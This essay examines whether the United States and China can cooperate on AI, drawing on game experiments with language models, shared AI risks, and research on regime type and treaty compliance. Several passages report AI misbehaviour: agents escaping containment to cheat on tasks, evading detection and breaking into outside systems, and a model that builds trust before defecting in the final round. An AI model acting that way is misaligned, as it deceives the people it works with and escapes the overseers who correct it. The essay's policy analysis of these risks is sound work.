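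*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes training AI models to reach agreement between characters with opposed values, such as one who thinks speed matters most and one who always wants the cheapest option. Another model judges whether the two have accepted the same plan. The characters don't need to share each other's values, but the judge can count an agreement as reached while they are still discussing minor details of how to carry it out. In diplomacy, the disagreement is often over the details. A government that used AI negotiators would want a stricter judge, and people willing to report that the talks have failed.

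### How much AI models cooperate

AI agents already buy things and negotiate for people, so it also makes sense to ask whether agents from different countries can cooperate. Researchers usually test cooperation with games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5.

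Research on cooperation between artificial agents is much older than language models. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments in which tit-for-tat, a simple program that cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move, did especially well. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) studied agents that learned by trial and error and had preferences ranging from selfish to altruistic. In one of its two games, mixed populations that leaned strongly toward altruism earned the highest total rewards. Diversity can evidently help a group, but the experiments didn't involve human politics or language.

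Language models from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the ten games about cooperation, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

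The cooperation rates Affonso published allow a rough comparison between countries, though Affonso doesn't make one. Among the 16 models that played against one another, three Chinese models cooperated 39 percent of the time on average and 12 American models 28 percent. Three models are too few to show that Chinese AI is more cooperative, especially since the American rates ranged from 1.5 to 57 percent. Some models from different countries behaved very similarly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash cooperated 71 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 7 percent after its partner had not, compared with 69 and 5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

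*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) also found that the company mattered more than the country. Models from four Chinese companies wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and one American model turned them all into code. The strategies then competed in a population of 12, starting with four of each type, and more successful strategies replaced less successful ones until only one type remained.

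With the standard instructions, aggressive strategies took over in 1 percent of runs for Qwen, 2 percent for Moonshot's Kimi, 8 percent for Zhipu's GLM and 9 percent for DeepSeek. The average was 5 percent, the same as for four American models in earlier work, though that work did not use one model to write all the code.

Mistakes did far more damage than the choice of company. When each move had a 10 percent chance of being switched to its opposite, aggressive strategies took over in 28 to 44 percent of runs. Governments also misread each other's moves, but unlike these programs, they can ask for an explanation. This is a good argument for a channel where states can discuss incidents, although populations of competing programs are only a loose analogy for two states.

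### American and Chinese models in the same game

Many experiments don't mix models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), for example, covers four American models and a Chinese one, but each played only against itself. Besides Affonso's, at least two experiments from 2026 put American and Chinese models together.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used five American models or versions of models and one from Qwen, in every possible combination. The models played four games in which cooperation costs the individual but helps the group, and each had instructions to maximize its own points. The researchers then added arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. On their scale, 0 percent means that nobody cooperates and 100 percent that everyone does:

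| Arrangement | How it works | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation | Players change partners and can see a partner's record | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and again | 59% |
| Mediation | A neutral program chooses for players who let it | 70% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

A contract works by changing the payoffs. In this study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the victim gets nothing. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must give the victim 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector brings 2 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so neither has to become kinder for them to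 cooperate.

The arrangement therefore mattered far more than any willingness to cooperate, which the models almost entirely lacked when they met only once. This is encouraging for states with opposed values. But the software carried out every contract automatically, and no court can enforce a contract on Washington or Beijing. Repeated interaction is closer to their situation because it needs no outside enforcer, and it still produced good results.

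Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored best. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation rose to at least 99 percent, partly because users dropped the weaker models. A government can't replace its rival in this way.

Contracts may also work less well when the parties have different strengths. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that AI agents writing their own contracts performed poorly in unequal situations. The United States leads in chips and China leads in rare earth processing, so most deals between them would be unequal in some way.

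The other experiment used the newest models. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol in a group with Chinese models from the GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models played two games on three maps, with five rounds on each map. They could watch each other but not talk, and each saw only its own score.

In the first game, apples grow only if someone cleans a shared river, and cleaning takes time away from picking them. Claude kept cleaning while the DeepSeek and Qwen models almost stopped. The mixed group picked more apples than any group of five identical models except five Claudes. But Claude scored far lower than it did among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

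In the second game, apples grow back faster if players leave more of them on the trees. Five Claudes made the orchard last much longer than any other group of identical models, though they eventually emptied it too. In the mixed group, Claude soon gave up on saving apples, writing in its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The group emptied the orchard as quickly as the less patient models did on their own.

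These games correspond to different problems in AI. An American company that fixes a flaw in software used worldwide protects Chinese hospitals too, even if China does nothing in return. Slowing down AI development is more like sparing the apples, because one side's restraint achieves little if the other takes what it leaves. A government can reasonably fix software flaws on its own and still demand an agreement before it slows AI development.

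The results don't show a divide between the countries. In groups of identical models, both OpenAI's models and the Chinese models cleaned less in later rounds and stripped the orchard early. Claude was the exception, but it was also the strongest player overall, so its restraint may have come from better planning as much as from its values.

No published study seems to have tested whether American and Chinese models cooperate less with each other than with models from their own country. Affonso's data could help answer this, since the paper gives prisoner's dilemma cooperation rates for every pairing of 16 models, including American models paired with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. But it doesn't compare these mixed pairs with pairs from the same country. Guo's experiment also gave the models no reason to treat a partner as foreign.

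What a model knows about its partner can affect whether it cooperates. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned how similar their partner was to them. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, Gemini cooperated at high rates once the similarity reached 60 percent, while DeepSeek never cooperated more than 42 percent of the time. A label such as "Chinese agent" or "American agent" might have a comparable effect, and researchers could test this cheaply.

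The number of players also affects cooperation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that results for the whole group collapsed as the share of selfish agents grew, and that large groups tended to end up with mostly selfish strategies. Groups of four did somewhat better in two of the three games. An agreement between two governments has the advantage of involving few players, at least until other countries can build equally dangerous AI.

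### How the same skills can do harm

Skills that help two parties cooperate can also help one exploit the other. An agent that understands what its partner fears can use that knowledge to choose its threats, and if it can bind itself to a promise, it can also bind itself to a threat. Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones and can be hard to develop separately.

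Affonso's results include a possible example of strategic trust-building. In ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer punish it. Its written reasoning often referred to trust and reputation until the last round. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Like Gemini, a government could keep small agreements for years and break them once it had a decisive lead. A state's past good behavior is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it no longer feared punishment.

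Cooperation can also harm people outside the deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, treats collusion as one of three ways groups of AI agents can fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict. For example, companies' pricing agents might keep prices high together. The United States and China could similarly agree to keep the most powerful AI for themselves, or to help each other watch their own citizens. Both governments might gain from such an agreement, but it would still be bad. Liberal values are therefore useful for judging a deal, even if the two sides don't need to share them to make it.

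### What the games leave out

The games are a poor test of political values. A preference for party rule or free elections has no obvious effect on how a model picks apples in a game, and in some experiments the models are told to care only about points. The results show that models from different makers can cooperate under the right arrangements, but not that a model trained to defend the Communist Party and one trained to limit state power could agree on rules for political speech.

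The games also leave out the voters, generals and rival politicians a government has to satisfy, and stakes such as Taiwan's future. A player in the prisoner's dilemma knows the payoffs and usually learns what its partner did, while a government may not know either. Real negotiators can also refuse to take part, bring in allies or link the dispute to other issues.

A government that used an AI negotiator could retrain it after the deal or replace it with a different model. Updates made for other reasons can also change an agent's behavior a great deal. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. An AI agent's promise therefore cannot be more reliable than the government or company that controls the agent.

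## Which AI dangers give both countries a reason to cooperate

In the game experiments, contracts made cooperation worthwhile by changing the payoffs. A shared danger can do the same without a contract. If an accident in a Chinese laboratory would also harm Americans, the United States benefits from that laboratory's safety and may make concessions to improve it.

Suppose a country would lose 100 points if it caused an AI accident, and precautions that use up 8 points would cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 4 percent. The precautions would reduce its average loss by only 6 points, so it wouldn't take them for its own sake.

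If an accident would harm only the country that caused it, the rival has no reason to care. But if the rival would also lose 100 points, one country's precautions save each country 6 points. If both agree to take precautions, each gives up 8 points and saves 12. With these numbers, the deal is worthwhile if the rival would suffer at least a third as much as the country that caused the accident.

If a new technique meant that precautions set a country back 5 points instead of 8, each country would use it without a deal. A country that invented it could gain up to 6 points by giving it to its rival for free. The countries need agreed limits only for precautions that set a country back more than they save it. More precautions do so in a close race, because slowing down could lose a country its lead.

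### Sorting the dangers

| Danger | Harm that would cross the border | What weakens the common interest |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over very capable AI | Nearly all | Fear of what a rival would do with AI it can control |
| A pathogen made with AI's help | Probably most | Safeguards cost some developers more than others |
| Cyberattacks by criminals or terrorists | Depends on the target | A government may tolerate attacks on its rival |
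| A military accident that starts a war | Nearly all | Each side wants the better weapons |
| Bias, loss of privacy, unemployment | Little | Each government can act alone |

Loss of control means people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. A system that escaped might copy itself to computers in any country, so it could endanger people everywhere, regardless of which country developed it.

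But a country doesn't always gain when its rival's AI becomes safer. In the race model, the gain depends on the country's enmity towards its rival. If the rival is going to win, raising its chance of avoiding disaster by 10 percentage points is worth 0.05 to a team with an enmity of 0.5, but nothing to a team with an enmity of 1, which thinks superintelligence controlled by Beijing would be as bad as superintelligence controlled by nobody. This problem arises only with AI powerful enough to decide the contest. Neither government benefits if an ordinary AI agent escapes and damages banks.

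How easily terrorists can misuse AI depends on the weakest safeguards they can find. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Kyle Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive AI in either country. Suppose American models refused 99 percent of requests for help with a pathogen and Chinese models refused 60 percent. Terrorists would use a Chinese model, and raising the American figure to 99.9 percent would do almost nothing to stop them.

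Open-weight models make this problem harder, since users can modify them to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers might have to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, or stop publishing their most capable models. A ban on publishing would hurt Chinese companies more, because the leading American ones already keep their best models private. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, wants safeguards against specific kinds of misuse rather than broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities.

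The United States and China have a weaker common interest in preventing cybercrime than in preventing the release of a contagious disease. The disease would probably spread from one country to the other, but hackers who steal from an American bank may not harm China.

A military accident could start a war that neither government wants. Chan gives the example of a group that attacks one country and makes the attack look as if it came from another. The two governments might clear up the confusion by talking quickly. Helping China make its military drones more reliable would reduce accidents in peacetime, but it would also hurt American chances in a war. Sharing technology makes more sense when it only prevents unintended use, as with the locks for nuclear weapons whose basic design the United States gave the Soviet Union.

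Biased hiring software and invasive cameras mostly harm people in the country that uses them. The two governments can learn from each other's mistakes, but each can fix its own without the other's consent. Exports are a partial exception, because a flawed driverless car can harm people in the country that imports it.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Even when both countries would gain from safer AI, working on it together has risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four:

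1. The research could advance the most capable AI in the world, including its dangerous abilities.
2. It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
3. It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
4. It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They then judged how serious each risk is in four areas of work:

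| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

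Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft. They suit cooperation best because they mostly record what both sides already know. Governments sometimes use standards to favor their own companies, but Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese misuse of the standard-setting process is the exception.

Research on verification is also a good candidate for cooperation. It develops ways to check claims that developers have already made, such as how much computing power they used to train a model, and the checks needn't reveal anything else about the model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data center might still learn about its chips and security systems, and a partner could build a secret way to fake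 compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Evaluations are riskier because testers need methods that bring out a model's full abilities, and the same methods can make the model more useful. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test of weapons knowledge can also give a hostile developer a score to aim for, and writing it may require secret expertise. Rivals could avoid much of this risk by starting with tests for false or biased answers.

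Infrastructure means shared tools for safety research, including computers. A shared computing center could run safety experiments. A partner could also use it to develop something harmful, though each side would have a better chance of noticing what the other was doing there. Software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, has fewer risks.

These ratings are the judgments of 22 researchers, all at Western institutions, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. Protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little that is new. Quicker tests for dangerous abilities would do more to make a race safer, but they fall in one of the riskier areas for cooperation. Joint testing isn't easy even within one country. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test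 each other's public models.

University researchers in the United States and China already work together on AI. Bucknall and colleagues report that the two countries collaborate on AI research more than any other pair. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. But most AI safety research came from Americans who had no foreign co-authors. Counts of papers also exclude the work that frontier companies keep secret.

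### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

Two governments are more likely to cooperate on a danger that both already worry about. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company reports. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

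Researchers fluent in English and Chinese read every document line by line and picked out 430 passages about particular risks or policies. Two of them separately rated how closely the two countries agreed on each topic and resolved disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" meant overlap with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different views.

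| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; simulated attacks |
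| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot projects |

American and Chinese documents agreed most on ordinary product quality, where little of the harm crosses borders. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was only moderate and varied a lot from one capability to another. Both countries' documents covered chemical and biological weapons, although the American ones did so more often, and both covered the theft of models. American documents gave much more coverage to AI that persuades people on a large scale, copies itself or escapes human control.

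The two countries also approached weapons differently. A Chinese state think tank tested whether models gave out information on hazardous chemicals, but it treated this as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. President Biden's order on AI was more concerned with whether a model made a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone. A model that refused to name a poison could pass the Chinese test but still fail the American one if it helped a user fix a laboratory procedure.

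Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals. They would leave the safety of commercial products to technical standards bodies. Unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas, such as special rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

The comparison is dated because it relies heavily on Biden's rescinded order. It also includes 13 documents from Chinese companies but only three from American ones. Siddiqui and colleagues didn't measure how consistently different readers would classify the same passage.

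### What newer documents cover

The US government has remained concerned about the most dangerous kinds of AI misuse since the change of president. The Trump administration's plan of July 2025 calls for the government to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025 also covers the misuse of knowledge about such weapons. In June 2026, American cybersecurity officials and their counterparts in four allied countries warned that AI was making cyberattacks easier, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*.

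Official Chinese statements about losing control of AI are often stronger than American ones. The Chinese government's 2023 initiative calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar remarks, including one from a Chinese official who wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The collection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and it is selective, as its title suggests. Speeches also don't oblige any company to make its systems possible to stop. The Trump administration's plan supports research on controlling AI, partly because the armed forces can't easily use systems they can't predict.

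Chinese rules for companies are less ambitious than the speeches. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a 2024 version of China's safety standard for generative AI mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the mention. In the United States, companies run the most detailed tests for dangerous capabilities, mostly voluntarily. The two governments now seem to agree more on the dangers than on which tests to require of developers.

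In a report described in GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, the think tank Strategic Foresight Group found that policymakers in very different political systems keep returning to the same four extreme risks. These include AI cyberattacks, possibly on nuclear command systems, and AI help with biological and chemical weapons. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, who saw "more similarities than differences" between the United States and China on AI safety.

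### Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Some Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened a meeting near Oxford that became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the participants warned that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity".

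In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed "red lines", or things AI must never do. No AI should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", according to the statement quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. AI also shouldn't seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

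The red line against AI improving itself without human approval and assistance has become harder to apply now that AI does a growing share of building its successors. Companies can say that people still approve and assist the work, but the rule doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough. If the US and China adopted it, they would probably need to define enough involvement with examples.

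Later statements focused more on enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for emergency agreements between states and for research on how to verify safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they said that some AI systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' control, and they asked for an international body to help make red lines verifiable.

The 2026 meeting in London concentrated on misuse. Its declaration predicted that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It warned that biological misuse was "not far behind" and that loss of control could follow. Putting misuse first suits both governments, because they can worry about cyberattacks without believing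 in superintelligence.

*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organizers' overview, lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. A few signatories work for AI developers. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and Zhipu's chief scientist and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. The organizers list nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba for the first three statements, and nobody signed on behalf of the American or Chinese government.

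The statements show that the concern isn't only Western, but not what a typical scientist in either country thinks, because people who go to such meetings are more worried about AI than most. The organizers say Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the red lines in 2024, though that response didn't commit them to anything.

### Political control, stronger AI and free riders

One objection to cooperation is that the Chinese government's idea of safety includes political control. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports that a Chinese expert described the government as very concerned about AI's social, cultural and political effects. Naming specific dangers in an agreement, as Qi recommends, would solve much of this problem.

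Political control is a more serious problem for Chan's proposal that the countries share information about people who try to misuse AI. Beijing has treated some exiled Uyghur activists as terrorists, and it might ask American companies about their accounts. The countries could avoid this by sharing attack methods and examples of dangerous requests, but not names. They would then catch fewer criminals together, but each could still improve its own defenses.

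A second objection is that safety research can make a rival's AI more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, makes them both safer and more useful. Hinton suggested in Shanghai that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share only the results, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. This would keep foreigners away from a country's best models, but the results could still help a rival's army build weapons that follow orders more reliably.

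How much a country gives away by sharing research depends on what its rival could learn anyway. If American researchers are about to publish a technique, explaining it to Chinese colleagues gives away very little. Governments should be much more careful about sharing secret methods that bring out a model's full abilities.

A third objection is that each country may leave the precautions to the other. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, describes AI safety as a public good, the economists' term for something that benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute. In the example at the start of this section, each country can expect to lose 16 points if both take precautions, including the points lost to the precautions themselves, but only 14 if its rival alone takes them. So each would like to skip its own precautions while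 the other keeps to the deal.

The temptation to rely on others' safety efforts is smaller between two large countries than among many small ones. If two equal countries share the benefits of safety research, each gets half, while each of 20 equal countries would get only 5 percent. Although a country can copy its rival's published research, its rival's careful laboratories don't make its own any safer. And where terrorists look for the weakest safeguards, a country that neglects its own puts itself in danger too. The temptation is probably greatest when the safety measure is an expensive slowdown in AI development.

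### Whether leaders believe in the danger

These incentives matter only if leaders believe the danger is real. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance as saying that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". At a United Nations meeting in the summer of 2026, a White House adviser emphasized adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In written submissions before the meeting, governments ranked helping countries develop and use AI first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Kulacki's Chinese expert said that the possibility of AGI wasn't driving Communist Party policy.

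Incidents in 2026 have made some of these dangers harder to dismiss. In September, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, which notes that AI models from several organizations had broken into outsiders' computer systems. The letter calls for developers to keep models with strong hacking abilities off the internet by default, and for an international body to record containment failures.

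These incidents are good evidence that one developer's mistake can harm uninvolved people, but weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because the damage was limited. The letter also points out that people can see them either as a failure to give AI the right goals or as careless cybersecurity. A leader who blames careless cybersecurity may just order companies to build stronger barriers, but would still want the rival's barriers to hold.

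Both governments have paid more attention to the problem since then. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe AI as a major topic at the United Nations and the Trump-Xi summit in September. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the incident channel the two countries proposed that month is meant for threats to national security. The agents' misbehavior probably helped, but the governments had already agreed in May to hold new talks on AI safety.

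A government can join talks without believing in the danger. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for what Washington can learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Better evidence of belief would be a government accepting a real disadvantage, for example by making its own companies delay a model until they had fixed a problem that could harm the other country.

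## How opposed states make agreements that hold

Many people who see the rivalry as a contest of values think agreements with Beijing are worth little because authoritarian governments break their word. Drexel expects rivals to develop some shared controls on AI, but thinks a "good-faith agreement" between the United States and China is politically infeasible. If this distrust is justified, Washington should accept only deals that it can check, or that would do little harm if China cheated. Beijing also has to consider whether it can rely on the United States, which has left several major agreements since 2000.

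### Why a leader might keep a promise

The best-known theory of when leaders are believable first dealt with threats rather than promises. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders repeatedly choose whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down in public suffers political damage at home, such as losing an election. These "audience costs" grow as the confrontation continues and make bluffing dangerous.

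Suppose a leader threatens a rival but isn't willing to fight. The leader gains 10 points if the rival gives way and loses 5 by backing down, so bluffing is worthwhile if the rival gives way more than a third of the time. If the leader would lose 40 points by backing down, bluffing is worthwhile only if the rival gives way more than 80 percent of the time. A rival therefore has more reason to believe a leader who would suffer badly at home for retreating.

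Fearon argued that democracies have stronger domestic audiences and can therefore show their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. Other scholars extended the idea to promises, since voters can also punish a leader who breaks one. On this view, a dictator's promise is less credible because nobody can punish the dictator for breaking it.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged this view of dictators in 2008. Most autocrats depend on senior officials who can remove them, as Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The plotters succeeded partly because Khrushchev didn't control the secret police. Weeks argued that autocrats have audience costs if these officials can act together, if they dislike seeing their leader back down, and if foreigners can tell that the leader is at risk. These conditions usually hold where a party runs the state, but fail in "personalist"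 regimes, where one person controls the security services and hands out the important jobs.

Weeks tested this on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. If a threat is believable, its target should be less likely to respond with military action of its own. After adjusting for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute, Weeks estimated these chances of a military response:

| Government making the threat | Chance that the target responds with military action |
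|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 27% |
| Single-party state | 27% |
| Monarchy in which the ruling family shares power | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Earlier studies had found a democratic advantage because they put all autocracies in one group.

China has been a single-party state since 1949, but it has become more personalist under Xi Jinping, who abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and has purged many senior generals. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether other leaders could still remove him. The figure for single-party states may therefore be too favorable to today's China.

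It is also unclear how much audience costs matter in practice. There are few clear examples since 1945 of leaders standing firm in a crisis because they feared punishment for bluffing, and voters often seem to care more about the policy than about their leader's consistency. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates these costs country by country, without assuming they are higher in democracies, and finds that a free press matters as well as the type of government.

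A free press may matter even more for promises than for threats. Everyone can see a leader back down in a crisis, but a government can break an agreement in secret. Officials who would punish a Chinese leader for a humiliating retreat might welcome a secret AI project that put China ahead. In the United States, journalists, members of Congress or employees would be more likely to expose such a project, though the government has kept large military programs secret before.

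### What the record of agreements shows

In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) found that pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies cooperated more readily than mixed pairs. The study used a game-theoretic model and a large collection of recorded events between states. Leeds attributes the difference to how well leaders can commit themselves, withstand a failed policy, and adjust when circumstances change. Democratic leaders find it easier to commit but harder to adjust, so a democracy has more to fear from a partner that can change course quickly.

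The United States and China are a mixed pair, so this finding supports the pessimists. But it is about how readily such pairs cooperate, not whether they can. Mixed pairs may also have had more disputes to begin with.

The kind of autocracy also matters. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found in 2014 that single-party governments cooperated more than personalist ones from 1990 to 2004. *Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014) found that regimes dominated by a "boss", a leader whom other officials can't restrain, were more likely than democracies to sign treaties and less likely to comply with them. Other autocracies differed little or not at all from democracies. Governments of all kinds were also more willing to sign treaties with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply with those treaties.

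Chyzh's results support a narrower version of the premise, that some autocrats sign easily and cheat often. If Xi now resembles a boss, his signature is weak evidence of what China will do. If the party can still restrain him, China's promises may be about as reliable as a democracy's.

Whether an agreement holds also depends on its subject. *Cooperative Autocracies* (2018) finds that autocracies more readily sign treaties that protect foreign investors, and appear to comply with them better. Investors have little faith in an autocrat's courts, so the autocrat gains more from a promise that outsiders can enforce. Cheating is also hard to hide, because an investor who loses a factory will complain loudly. Mazumder (2017), in *Autocracies and the International Sources of Cooperation*, found that autocracies more central to the network of trade agreements start fewer military disputes. This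 fits the idea that autocrats protect arrangements they profit from, though peaceful governments may simply sign more trade agreements.

Governments choose what to sign, which weakens all of this evidence. A state that promises only what it already intends to do will have an excellent record of compliance. Democracies appear especially careful about which military commitments they make, so their good compliance may partly reflect modest promises. Investment and trade agreements are also much easier to observe than AI research.

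### Whether democracies keep their word

The strongest worry about democracies keeping agreements is that the leaders who made them may soon be out of office. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. It has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. Presidents have usually been able to withdraw without a vote in Congress, and a new president can take office every four years.

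Statistical studies suggest that changes of leader disrupt the international commitments of autocracies more than those of democracies. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that new leaders change foreign policy mainly when they depend on different groups of supporters than their predecessors did, and that elections and policymaking rules limit such changes in democracies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that a change in the leader's supporters made autocracies, but not democracies, more likely to abandon a military alliance. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a new leader greatly increases the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization for an autocracy, but not for a democracy.

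These are averages over many countries, and American politics has become more polarized than it was in most of the years they cover. They are also a poor guide to China, where Xi has ruled since 2012. In the next few years, an agreement on AI probably faces more risk from a change of president in Washington than from a change of leader in Beijing. The risk of secret cheating is higher in Beijing, where employees and journalists have less freedom to reveal it.

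Leaving an agreement openly is less dangerous than cheating, because the other side gets a warning. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice, which was plenty because missile defenses take many years to build. The American lead in AI is about six months, so a company could gain a significant advantage between a withdrawal and its rival's response. An AI agreement would need inspections that continue during the notice period, and it should not leave one side far behind if the other quits.

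### Five Cold War agreements

The Soviet Union kept some agreements with the West and broke others, so its form of government can't fully explain what happened. The terms of the agreements explain a good deal:

| Agreement | How each side could check it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow (1963) | Regular test messages | Both sides kept it working and used it in crises |
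| Smallpox eradication (from 1959) | Health workers searched for cases | The last natural case occurred in 1977 |
| Limits on missiles and missile defenses (1972) | Satellites | Both mostly complied, with one serious Soviet violation |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons program |
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Inspectors on site, plus satellites | Both destroyed their missiles, but the treaty collapsed in 2019 |

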